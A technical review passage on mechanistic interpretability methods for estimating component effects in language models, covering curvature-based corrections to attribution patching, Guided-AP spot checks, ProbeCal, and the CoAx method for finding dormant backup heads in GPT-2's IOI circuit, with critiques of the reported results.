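1. Take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and average the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over the five.
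2. In each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size across the examples.
3. Score each head by its share of these directions, relative to its number of weights, times a measure of how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way.

This takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes per task. EAP would need 200 forward and 100 backward passes for 100 prompt pairs, but someone would have to write the contrasting prompts.

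The researchers compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and a variant of EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. They patched the top-ranked heads cumulatively and measured how quickly the output changed. On the six tasks in the main comparison, SCA did about as well as the EAP methods or better, and on four of them it was ahead of all three within the top ten heads. On IOI, SCA and EAP-IG tied because all top ten heads in both rankings belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit.

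Cumulative patching could be a better test for missing backups than MIB's scores. If the researcher replaces the top-ranked heads' values with contrasting ones and lets the rest of the model respond, any backup missing from the top of the ranking can take over and preserve the output. The paper describes its results this way, but its formula instead restores clean values in the contrasting run, which would largely remove this advantage.

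SCA's list of heads specific to IOI suggests that backups remain difficult to find. Six of its seven heads are in the known circuit, including two of the three name movers but only one of the eight backups.

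## Using curvature and spot checks to find unreliable estimates

Li and Subramani showed that two gradient methods can rank the same components very differently, but not which ranking is closer to the true effects. In 2026, two groups proposed ways to try to measure the error in gradient estimates. In June, Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as an activation changes. In October, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effects of a few components exactly and used the errors in those estimates to correct the rest.

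### The error as a curvature term

Attribution patching assumes that the slope of the output stays constant while a component moves from its clean to its contrasting value. Write δ for that move, n(x′) − n(x). Keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion gives

I(n) = ∂L/∂n · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation, taken at the clean value. The first term is the attribution patching estimate Î(n), so

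error = I(n) − Î(n) = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

If the component is a single number, δᵀHδ is the second derivative times δ². Suppose δ = 1 and the slope rises steadily from 2 to 4 over that interval. Attribution patching predicts a change of 2, but the true change is 3. Half the curvature term is 1, which accounts for the difference. The remainder is zero here because the slope changes at a constant rate.

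In general, the remainder is at most C‖δ‖³/6, where C is the fastest rate at which the curvature changes along the path. Halving the patch cuts the curvature term to a quarter and this limit to an eighth, so the curvature term dominates when patches are small. Zhang and Wang estimated C by measuring the curvature at three points. The resulting limit held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the fastest change, which may explain the exceptions and means that the estimated limit is not guaranteed to hold.

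### Scoring how doubtful an estimate is

Zhang and Wang compare the curvature term with the estimate that it would correct:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Î(n)|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. At a score of 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate, so it could double the estimate or cancel it.

An estimate that is small because of cancellation gets a high score. In the 4-layer GradDrop example, the gradient estimate of the indirect effect was −0.99 instead of −0.90, so attribution patching gave a total effect of 0.01 instead of 0.10. If the curvature term accounts for the missing 0.09, the score is 9. The same error in a component with only the indirect effect would give a score of 0.09. The scores differ because the error is divided by the estimate, which cancellation makes much smaller in the first case.

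The score can also distinguish this component from one whose effects really cancel, which GradDrop can't do. If the true indirect effect were −0.99, the estimate of 0.01 would be right, the curvature term should be close to zero, and the score would be low.

Dividing by the estimate also causes false alarms. A component with an estimate of 0.0001 and an error of 0.0002 scores 2, although its effect is negligible. Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute error in such cases. They tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random bad estimate scores higher than a random good one, was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of flagged estimates were bad.

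Since the threshold flagged 40% of all the estimates, these figures imply about 1,440 flags, of which about 520 were correct, and about 65 missed bad estimates. Checking 40% of the estimates is manageable for a few hundred heads, but for the 5.2 million neurons that Pythia-12B has on the Barcelona prompt, it would mean checking about two million.

The score works much better on components that matter. Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of their true effect, and the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest effects. A false negative has a large true effect by definition, so it would fall into a quarter where the score works well. Researchers don't know the true effects in advance, but they can avoid many false alarms by ranking components by their corrected estimates instead of by the score.

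### Correcting the estimate

The correction adds half the curvature term, δᵀHδ, to the estimate. The full Hessian H would take too much memory for large activations, but the correction needs only its product with δ, the Hessian-vector product (HVP). One backward pass gives the gradient, and the dot product of the gradient with δ is a single number. A second backward pass from that number gives Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ.

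A single second-order step can overshoot when the patch is large. Multi-step HVP divides the path into K equal steps and applies the second-order formula to each, using the gradient and curvature at the start of that step. The bound on each step's error is proportional to 1/K³, so the bound on the total error over K steps is proportional to 1/K², which makes it 25 times smaller with five steps than with one.

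The GELU neuron whose input moves from −4 to 2 needs this version. Its output rises by 1.95, but attribution patching predicts −0.003. The curvature at −4 is slightly negative, so one HVP step lowers the prediction to −0.037, further from the true value. The score of about 11 still correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. With five steps, the prediction is 1.98, because the later steps start where the function is no longer flat.

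Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure they call Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Compute the reliability score and flag the components above a threshold.
3. Correct the flagged components and keep the original estimates for the others.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, they report that correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the compute. However, the score used for flagging already contains the curvature term. Once a component's score is computed, the one-step correction takes a single addition, so skipping the unflagged components saves almost no compute. The 28% seems to leave out the compute needed for the scores. Flagging can save compute only if the third step takes more compute than the second, as with multi-step HVP or activation patching.

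### Accuracy across models

The next table gives the average error for the five most important heads, measured as in the comparison with GIM. Here, integrated gradients moves one head at a time.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
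| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-than | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual completion | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
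| Gemma-2-2B | Factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |
| Pythia-410M | Factual completion | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

(Zhang and Wang also report a drop from 7.41% to 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, but say in the same table that the task doesn't work with Gemma's tokenizer.)

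On IOI, five steps remove most of the error in four of the five models. In the fifth, Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for a second-order expansion, and five steps leave it only slightly below its original value.

No method helps much on factual completion, and curvature alone can't easily explain this. Integrated gradients for a single head must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, yet with ten points its error is still 32% to 64%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, its error rose from 17.26% with ten points to 18.47% with 35. Unless the output changes very abruptly along the path, some of this error must have another source, such as a difference in how the researchers computed the estimates and the true effects. Attribution patching may therefore be more accurate on these tasks than the table suggests.

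The corrections barely change the overall ranking of heads. Attribution patching's Kendall rank correlation with the true ranking was between 0.35 and 0.72, depending on the model and task, and one HVP step changed it by at most 0.015. The benefit comes from a few heads near the cutoff. On IOI, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. One HVP step raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half of the true effect, and moves the head up to 12th, so someone verifying heads in order would reach it 15 runs sooner. The correction also increased the number of correct heads in the top 20 from 19 to 20.

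Zhang and Wang also applied the correction to edges on six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. On IOI in GPT-2, five-step HVP reached a circuit performance ratio of 2.24, compared with 1.19 for edge attribution patching and 2.30 for the exact edge effects reported earlier. On the two Qwen-2.5 tasks it scored 1.76 and 1.33, well above the 1.21 and 0.85 for exact edge effects. If these scores are comparable, greater accuracy can't explain the higher scores on Qwen-2.5, because HVP approximates the exact effects.

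### Whether the error is local

Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that attribution patching fails because of the network downstream of the patched component, and that earlier fixes fall short because they use only curvature at the component itself. For attention heads, the first part is true almost by definition, because the head's output passes through a fixed matrix into the residual stream, so any curvature has to come from later steps.

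For MLP neurons, however, their own results suggest that most of the error is local. They patched neurons in Pythia-2.8B before GELU and, separately, after it. If the replacement values correspond, both patches have the same true effect, and the only step between them is the neuron's own GELU. The median error was 35.4% for patches before GELU and 6.2% for patches after it. One HVP step reduced the pre-GELU error to 15.6%, but a researcher would do better to compute GELU exactly and use the gradient from there on, as the QK fix does for softmax.

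Their evidence against local corrections comes from comparing a neuron's full curvature with the second derivative of its activation function, f″(z). The first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction gave errors above 750%. But by the chain rule, if the activation function turns z into a = f(z), then

full curvature = (∂L/∂a) × f″(z) + (∂²L/∂a²) × f′(z)²

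The local part of this is f″(z) times the gradient of the output. As written, the correction they tested omits the gradient, so it measures a change in the neuron's activation instead of a change in the output. We would expect a large error from that omission, so the error is little evidence about local corrections that include the gradient.

The argument applies even less to AtP*, since GradDrop isn't a local fix. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main table because it works on different components. That reason is fair for the QK fix but not for GradDrop, which can score any component.

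The only comparison with AtP* covers 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. For neurons before GELU, the error was 35.2% with attribution patching, 33.8% with AtP* and 11.7% with HVP. The same table lists AtP* as using the same compute as ordinary attribution patching, although GradDrop as Kramár and colleagues proposed it would add 24 backward passes for this model. Since GradDrop is meant only for choosing what to verify, a fairer test would compare how many important components each method misses.

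### Whether correcting a head is cheaper than patching it

Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head and prompt. Attribution patching takes 1, one HVP step takes 2, five steps take 10, and integrated gradients takes one for each point. They conclude that HVP is the only correction feasible for models with 8 billion or more parameters, since integrated gradients with ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

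Their count doesn't include activation patching, which gives the exact answer for a head in one forward pass. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, as before, gives the following costs for one head on one prompt:

| Method | Passes | Equivalent forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 forward | 1 | Exact |
| HVP, one step | 1 forward, 2 backward | 5 | Approximate |
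| HVP, five steps | 5 forward, 10 backward | 25 | Approximate |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 10 forward, 10 backward | 30 | Approximate |

For one step, all the heads can share the forward pass and the first backward pass, but each head needs its own second backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. If the researcher treats heads one at a time, patching a head always takes less compute than correcting its estimate.

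In practice the gap can be larger. When Zhang and colleagues timed both operations on Qwen3-8B, an HVP took 0.13 seconds, about 15 times as long as an exact measurement (0.009 seconds). Part of this difference arises because they ran the exact measurements in batches of 16 and the HVPs one at a time.

The correction would be worthwhile if a single HVP could serve every component, as a single backward pass does in attribution patching. An appendix to the June paper says that it can. The researcher multiplies the Hessian for all the components together by all their patches at once, then reads off each component's share. But component i's share is

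δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + sum over other components j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Only the first term is part of the effect of patching i alone. The others describe how i interacts with every other component. In the toy model where the output is A × B and both A and B fall from 1 to 0, attribution patching correctly estimates the effect of patching A alone as −1. The output has no curvature in A alone, so a correction for A alone would be zero. The batched correction includes A's interaction with B, which adds 0.5 and changes the estimate to −0.5.

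The reported accuracy therefore probably comes from treating heads separately, while some of the reported speed comes from the batched version. On models with 8 billion or more parameters, Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for one HVP step. That is plausible if hundreds of heads are treated separately for each of 50 to 200 prompts, but two backward passes per prompt would take only minutes. For edges in GPT-2, they report benchmark results from isolated corrections, but their reported time of 5.8 seconds for 32,491 edges and 100 examples is too short for that method.

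### Correcting one prompt with a few exact measurements

A single exact measurement takes little compute, so Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, makes a fixed number of them, usually 256 per layer. Some of these measurements provide information about the components it doesn't measure.

On a single prompt, attribution patching often errs in the same direction for most neurons in a layer. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in about half of the cases. Guided-AP estimates this common error as follows:

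1. Sort the neurons by estimated effect, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight random neurons from each group exactly.
2. Take the median difference between the true and estimated effects of these 64 neurons.
3. Measure the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates exactly.
4. Add the median difference to the estimates of all the neurons that remain unmeasured.

Suppose four unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and −0.01, and the median error in the sample is 0.02. After the shift, the errors are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.03. The last estimate is worse, but the total absolute error falls from 0.09 to 0.05.

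This lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with spending the same time verifying the largest estimates. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 11% to 24%. When the researchers recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the reduction on IOI in Gemma fell from 17% to 10%, so some of the common error may have come from rounding.

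The sample needs to be random. When the researchers instead took the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error on IOI nearly doubled, because large estimates go wrong in different ways from small ones. The median also did better than the mean, which a few extreme errors can distort.

An appendix compares Guided-AP with the other methods on 30 prompts per task. Errors are totaled over a layer and given as a percentage of the total true effect, and times are in seconds per layer. The HVP and integrated-gradient rows show results after correcting the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

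| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% (0.3 s) | 1.828% (0.3 s) | 1.404% (0.3 s) |
| Exact checks in order of estimate | 1.292% (2.6 s) | 1.725% (1.3 s) | 0.909% (1.7 s) |
| Exact checks in AtP* order | 1.286% (3.5 s) | 1.721% (2.7 s) | 0.898% (2.6 s) |
| HVP, one step | 1.321% (18.7 s) | 1.758% (18.7 s) | 1.029% (18.8 s) |
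| HVP, five steps | 1.313% (169 s) | 1.757% (169 s) | 0.928% (170 s) |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.313% (147 s) | 1.757% (147 s) | 0.924% (146 s) |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% (2.7 s) | 1.230% (1.3 s) | 0.723% (1.6 s) |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% (125 s) | 0% (53 s) | 0% (69 s) |

Only the plain exact checks have the same runtime as Guided-AP. The HVP and integrated-gradient methods took much longer and were less accurate than the exact checks. Five-step HVP on 256 neurons took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. This supports the conclusion from counting passes, and it comes from a team that includes both of HVP's inventors. These corrections gain so little because even a perfect correction of 256 neurons leaves the other 14,080 estimates unchanged, which contain most of the error.

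How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. In the larger experiment, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the average error on IOI below 1%, while verification took 16.4. On subject–verb agreement, verification reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP with 256 measurements never reached that target.

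The shift does little to help find missed components. It moves every unmeasured neuron by the same small amount, so a neuron with a true effect of −0.50 and an estimate of −0.05 stays near the bottom of the ranking. The random sample covers only 64 of 14,336 neurons, so the chance that it includes that neuron is less than 0.5%. Guided-AP does improve the estimates of thousands of small effects, which helps researchers who want to add effects up or compare their sizes.

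### Learning errors that recur across prompts

In its second form, Guided-AP learns from some prompts and applies the result to others. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 prompts per task for learning and 100 for testing. They spread 1,600 exact measurements over the 50 prompts, always measuring the heads with the largest estimates first, and recorded each measured head's errors.

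The typical size of a head's recorded errors helps decide which heads to verify on later prompts, and their signed average corrects the head's average estimated effect over the whole task. If a head's error is +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the rest, its average estimated effect is already right, but each single estimate is worth checking.

Correcting the averages cut the error on factual completion by 75% in Qwen3-8B, where the researchers had measured only 145 of 1,152 heads, and by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, where they had measured only 141 of 784. But it raised the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not be typical. They could not establish any gain on subject–verb agreement.

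Learning which heads to check also had mixed results. With 16 checks per prompt over 10,000 prompts, it lowered the error on IOI in Qwen3-8B by 12% compared with using the same total compute for more checks. On factual completion, it raised the error by 18% to 20%, because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

The measurements are also worthwhile only when an analysis covers many prompts. Where correcting the averages helps, the benefit offsets the extra measurement at about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Where learning helps choose checks, the researchers project that this takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. In an analysis of 100 prompts, checking more heads was always better. Most circuit studies use a few hundred prompts at most, so they would gain little from this form of Guided-AP.

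Spot checks can also miss the false negatives that matter most in a circuit search. Because sampling starts with the largest estimates, a head whose direct and indirect effects cancel on every prompt may never be sampled. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, the researchers measured only 121 of the 1,152 heads, so they learned nothing about the errors of the other 1,031.

A variant called ProbeCal covers every head by using curvature instead of exact measurements. Batched HVPs mix each head's own curvature with its interactions with other heads, so ProbeCal gives each head's patch a random sign. The interactions are then as likely to be positive as negative, and they average out over many repetitions, leaving each head's own curvature. On factual completion, ProbeCal lowered the error of the averages by 46%, which was less than exact measurements did. Unlike exact measurements, though, it helped in choosing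 spot checks.

ProbeCal's weakness is noise. For the median head in Qwen3-8B on IOI, the interaction terms together were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature. The experiment used 400 repetitions, eight on each of 50 prompts. If a head's curvature were the same on every prompt, that many repetitions would reduce the noise by a factor of 20, leaving it almost four times as large as the curvature.

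### Why self-repair stays in the target

HVP and Guided-AP both estimate the effect of activation patching one component at a time. If later components compensate for the patch, the small remaining effect is the correct value by this standard, so an estimate that matches it needs no correction.

A more accurate method can make self-repair harder to detect. In the case Nanda described, a backup responds only to the full patch, so attribution patching misses the repair and still ranks the component high. Multi-step HVP follows the output along the whole path, so it would include the backup's response and give the component a lower score. Guided-AP would do the same if the component were among those it measured.

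In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies in the quantity that activation patching measures. They show that the effect of patching one component also includes interaction effects, which depend on the states of the other components. As a result, activation patching misses some components in GPT-2's IOI circuit and makes others look more important than they are. Changing the estimator or the unit of analysis doesn't reliably remove these interactions.

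Interactions grow with the distance between a component's clean and patched activations, and they almost vanish where the model is close to linear between the two. Attribution patching is also accurate where the model is close to linear. A high reliability score could therefore be a reason to look for interactions as well as a sign of a bad estimate, although a model can also be nonlinear in one component without that component interacting with others.

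The terms that contaminate batched HVPs, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, are second-order estimates of how much patching one component changes the effect of patching another. In the toy model where either A or B is enough, patching A alone has no effect, and the gradient and curvature terms for A are both zero. The interaction term is −1, which is the entire loss from patching both. HVP discards this term and ProbeCal averages it away, because both methods estimate the effects of single components. The term would be useful in a search for backups, but the Hessian describes only small changes around the intact model, so the search could still miss a backup that responds only after a large disruption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that ranking components by their single effects will miss mechanisms that appear only when a researcher tests combinations.

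## Finding dormant backups by removing the main components first

Testing combinations of components soon becomes impractical, since even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 17 million groups of four. Gong and colleagues avoid this search with a method called conditional co-ablation (CoAx). They remove the components that the researcher already considers important, then look for others whose ablation now matters more than it did before. They published the method in July 2026 and have since revised the paper, changing some results considerably. The figures below are from the revised paper's tables unless stated otherwise.

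### The score

Call the components that the researcher removes the primary set, S. For each candidate u, CoAx compares the effect of ablating u with S present and with S removed:

effect with S present = logits of the intact model − logits with u ablated

effect with S removed = logits with S ablated − logits with S and u ablated

CoAx score = size of the effect with S removed − size of the effect with S present

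A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. A backup that becomes active when S is removed gets a positive score.

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the list into a single size, Gong and colleagues use a Fisher weighting, which gives more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. Write pᵢ for the intact model's probability of token i and vᵢ for the change in its logit. Then

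size = sum over tokens i of pᵢ × (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = sum over tokens i of pᵢ × vᵢ

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. If an ablation shifts every logit by the same amount, the size is zero, as it should be, because the softmax ignores such a shift. If it changes only one token's logit, by 1, the size is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.001.

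The researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer, because the score covers the whole vocabulary. This seems to matter on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where, by Gong and colleagues' measure, less than 1% of each documented backup's effect lies along the direction that separates the two names. The disadvantage is that the score ignores sign, so a head that opposes the answer more strongly after the ablation also scores high. An earlier version of the paper reports that the top ten heads included both heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it. After the name movers were removed, ablating one of the documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.21 on average, while ablating one of the others raised it by 0.12.

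CoAx takes two forward passes per candidate, plus two shared passes, one for the intact model and one for the model without S. With 141 candidate heads, that makes 284 forward passes per prompt and no backward passes. It needs few prompts, since 16 gave almost the same accuracy as 96. But the number of passes grows with the number of candidates, so scoring the 5.2 million neurons that Pythia-12B has on the Barcelona prompt would take more than ten million.

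### Why the intact model can't reveal a dormant backup

Suppose a model's output is p + b, where p = 1 is the primary component and b = max(0, 0.8 − p) is its backup. While p is 1, the backup contributes 0.

| Ablated | p | b | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | – |
| p | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Activation patching gives p an effect of only 0.2, because the measured effect includes the repair. Attribution patching gives p the full 1.0, because a small change in p around 1 leaves b at zero, so the slope of the output with respect to p is 1. Nanda described this situation.

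Activation patching and all the gradient methods, including GradDrop and GIM, give the backup b a score of zero because ablating it replaces zero with zero. CoAx measures no effect from ablating b when p is present, but an effect of 0.8 when p is removed.

If we add a third unit n that is always zero, the output is p + b + n. In the intact model, b and n both have an activation of 0, a gradient of 1 and an ablation effect of 0. Any score calculated from these three numbers is therefore the same for the backup b and the irrelevant unit n. Gong and colleagues prove that such models exist, so no score of this kind can always tell a backup from an irrelevant unit.

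The proof covers only backups that are completely dormant, and only scores based on one unit's activation, gradient and ablation effect. A researcher who read the weights that compute b, or ran the model on inputs where p was below 0.8, could identify the backup without ablating anything. The proof also doesn't rule out finding the IOI backups in the intact model, because they contribute a little there.

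A second result describes what the comparison between the two states measures. The interaction between p and b, their joint effect minus their separate ones, is −1.0 − (−0.2) − 0 = −0.8, which is the effect that conditioning exposed. Larger groups have interactions of their own, defined as whatever the smaller groups don't explain. The effect of ablating S and u together is the sum of all the interactions among them. Subtracting the effect of ablating S alone removes every term that doesn't involve u, so

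effect of u with S removed = effect of u alone + every interaction between u and members of S

With three primary heads, there are seven such interactions: three with one primary head, three with two, and one with all three. CoAx obtains their sum without measuring them individually. Measuring only the three pairwise interactions would take about twice as many passes and miss the other four.

But CoAx can also miss a component because of cancellation, in this case between the interactions it sums instead of between paths. If ablating one primary head makes u matter more and ablating another makes it matter less by the same amount, ablating both leaves u's importance unchanged and u scores zero.

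### Recovering the documented backups

The main test uses the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads. Eight of these are the backups that Wang and colleagues documented. The table gives each ranking's AUC for separating the backups from the other 133 heads, averaged over four samples of 96 prompts.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
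|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching (AtP) | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| AtP | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Name movers removed | 0.779 |
| AtP | Difference between the two | 0.911 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Difference between the two | 0.938 |
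| CoAx | Difference between the two | 0.941 |
| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Difference between the two | 0.971 |

An AUC of 0.941 means that about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a typical backup, compared with about 45 for AtP* in the intact model.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Looking only at the model without its name movers is less useful, because heads that were important all along still score high. Once the researcher takes the difference, even gradient estimates work nearly as well as CoAx, and they take much less compute. The AtP difference needs a forward and a backward pass in each state, equivalent to about six forward passes per prompt, compared with 284 for CoAx. Unlike CoAx, these estimates require the researcher to specify the right answer.

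The change in direct contribution does best, but Wang and colleagues used almost the same measurement to identify the backups. CoAx shares some of this advantage because it also measures heads after removing the name movers. To check for circularity, Gong and colleagues drew up a second list of backups using only the intact model, looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the output. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original. On the second list, CoAx scored 0.983, the change in direct contribution 0.985, and ablating one head at a time 0.444.

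With so few backups, small differences between methods mean little. The 95% confidence interval for CoAx on the original list runs from 0.885 to 0.986, which includes the scores of the AtP* difference and the change in direct contribution. It also includes the 0.984 reached by a variant of CoAx that divides the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because their theory applies to it directly and because dividing by the effect of a nearly dormant head is unstable.

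A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most of the top-ranked heads are backups. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, is 0.557 for CoAx, 0.620 for the change in direct contribution and 0.098 for AtP*. A random ranking would get roughly 0.06. CoAx has four documented backups in its top eight heads and six in its top twenty. AtP* has none in its top eight.

Two simple measurements on the intact model come close. Co-activation, the correlation between the strength of a head's output and that of the name movers, scores 0.93. Attention from the last position to the right name scores 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because both measurements use information that it excludes. But both score this high partly because all eight backups are in the last three layers. When the researchers ranked only the heads in those layers, co-activation fell to 0.776 and attention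 to 0.788, while CoAx scored 0.909.

CoAx's lead over the older methods depends a lot on how the researchers implement them. In the earlier version of the paper, CoAx scored 0.91 and AtP* 0.82, so the gap has grown from 0.09 to 0.28. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation also raises CoAx's score to 0.974 and the score for ablating one head at a time to 0.753, which is well above the 0.665 that the paper gives for the best intact-model baseline. CoAx leads in every version of the comparison, but the exact size of its lead isn't very informative.

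### Whether the right heads were removed

To test whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to make the backups stand out, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and size of the change to the output. Conditioning on these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is no better than chance. Sets of heads with other jobs in the IOI circuit also did much worse than the name movers. The S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.688, and the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, gave 0.359.

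LayerNorm was another possible explanation, because it rescales everything that remains after the name movers are ablated. When the researchers froze the scaling factors at their values from the intact run, the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling had been adding noise to the ranking. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average score of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030.

The researchers also weakened the name movers gradually instead of removing them. This is relevant to Nanda's suggestion that backup heads respond to a full patch but not to a small change.

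| Reduction in the name movers' output | Increase in the strength of the backups' output | Effect of ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 3.8% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 11.4% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 15.0% | 0.104 |

The response is almost a straight line, whereas b's response in the example stays at zero until p falls below 0.8. Averaging over eight heads and many prompts could hide sudden switches at different points. But if the response really is gradual, the gradient in the intact model already includes some of the repair, and attribution patching would exclude it less completely than in the example.

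### Completing the circuit and disabling it

A head that CoAx selects may do little of the repair, so Gong and colleagues repeated their freezing test on the CoAx heads. The test stops chosen heads from responding to the loss of the name movers. Freezing the top eight CoAx heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. This fits the earlier finding that about half of the repair comes from outside the documented list.

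A larger drop doesn't mean a better list of backups. The top eight heads by change in direct contribution caused a drop of 1.62, but they repeatedly included head 10.7, a negative name mover that freezing keeps at full strength. The top eight AtP* heads caused a drop of 1.36 but included no documented backups.

The researchers next tested whether adding the selected heads makes an incomplete circuit respond more like the full model. They removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit without backups, and measured how much their responses differed. They then added eight heads to the circuit and measured the difference again.

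| Heads added to the circuit | Incompleteness (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.474 |
| Random | 0.499 |
| Co-activation | 0.403 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.309 |
| Documented backups | 0.300 |
| CoAx | 0.236 |
| Size of ablation effect with name movers removed | 0.181 |

(The earlier version had reported a fall from 0.72 to 0.15 for CoAx, compared with 0.16 for the documented circuit.)

CoAx does better than the documented backups on this test, but the best result comes from a ranking with only one documented backup in its top eight. Freezing those eight heads lowered the logit difference by just 0.03, so they contributed little to the repair. A circuit can match the full model's response without containing the heads that produce it, so this test is a weak way to identify backups.

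In the reverse test, Gong and colleagues removed the selected heads along with the name movers, then compared the resulting logit difference with the one from removing the name movers and the documented backups. CoAx was off by 0.99, random heads by 1.24 and AtP* by 2.70, so CoAx was not much better than random selection.

Matching the documented backups may be the wrong goal for someone who wants to stop the model from doing the task. Accuracy on IOI was 78% after removing the heads CoAx selected and 71% after removing the documented backups, but 18% after removing the heads AtP* selected. The AtP* selection probably includes heads from earlier steps of the circuit that have less backup. Removing the AtP* heads also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much as removing the CoAx heads did.

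### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has a documented list of backup heads, so tests on other circuits need a different standard. In one test, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads, then froze individual heads to measure how much of the repair each one provided. They did this for four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, with three prompt templates for each kind, and compared the resulting ranking with the CoAx ranking on separate prompts.

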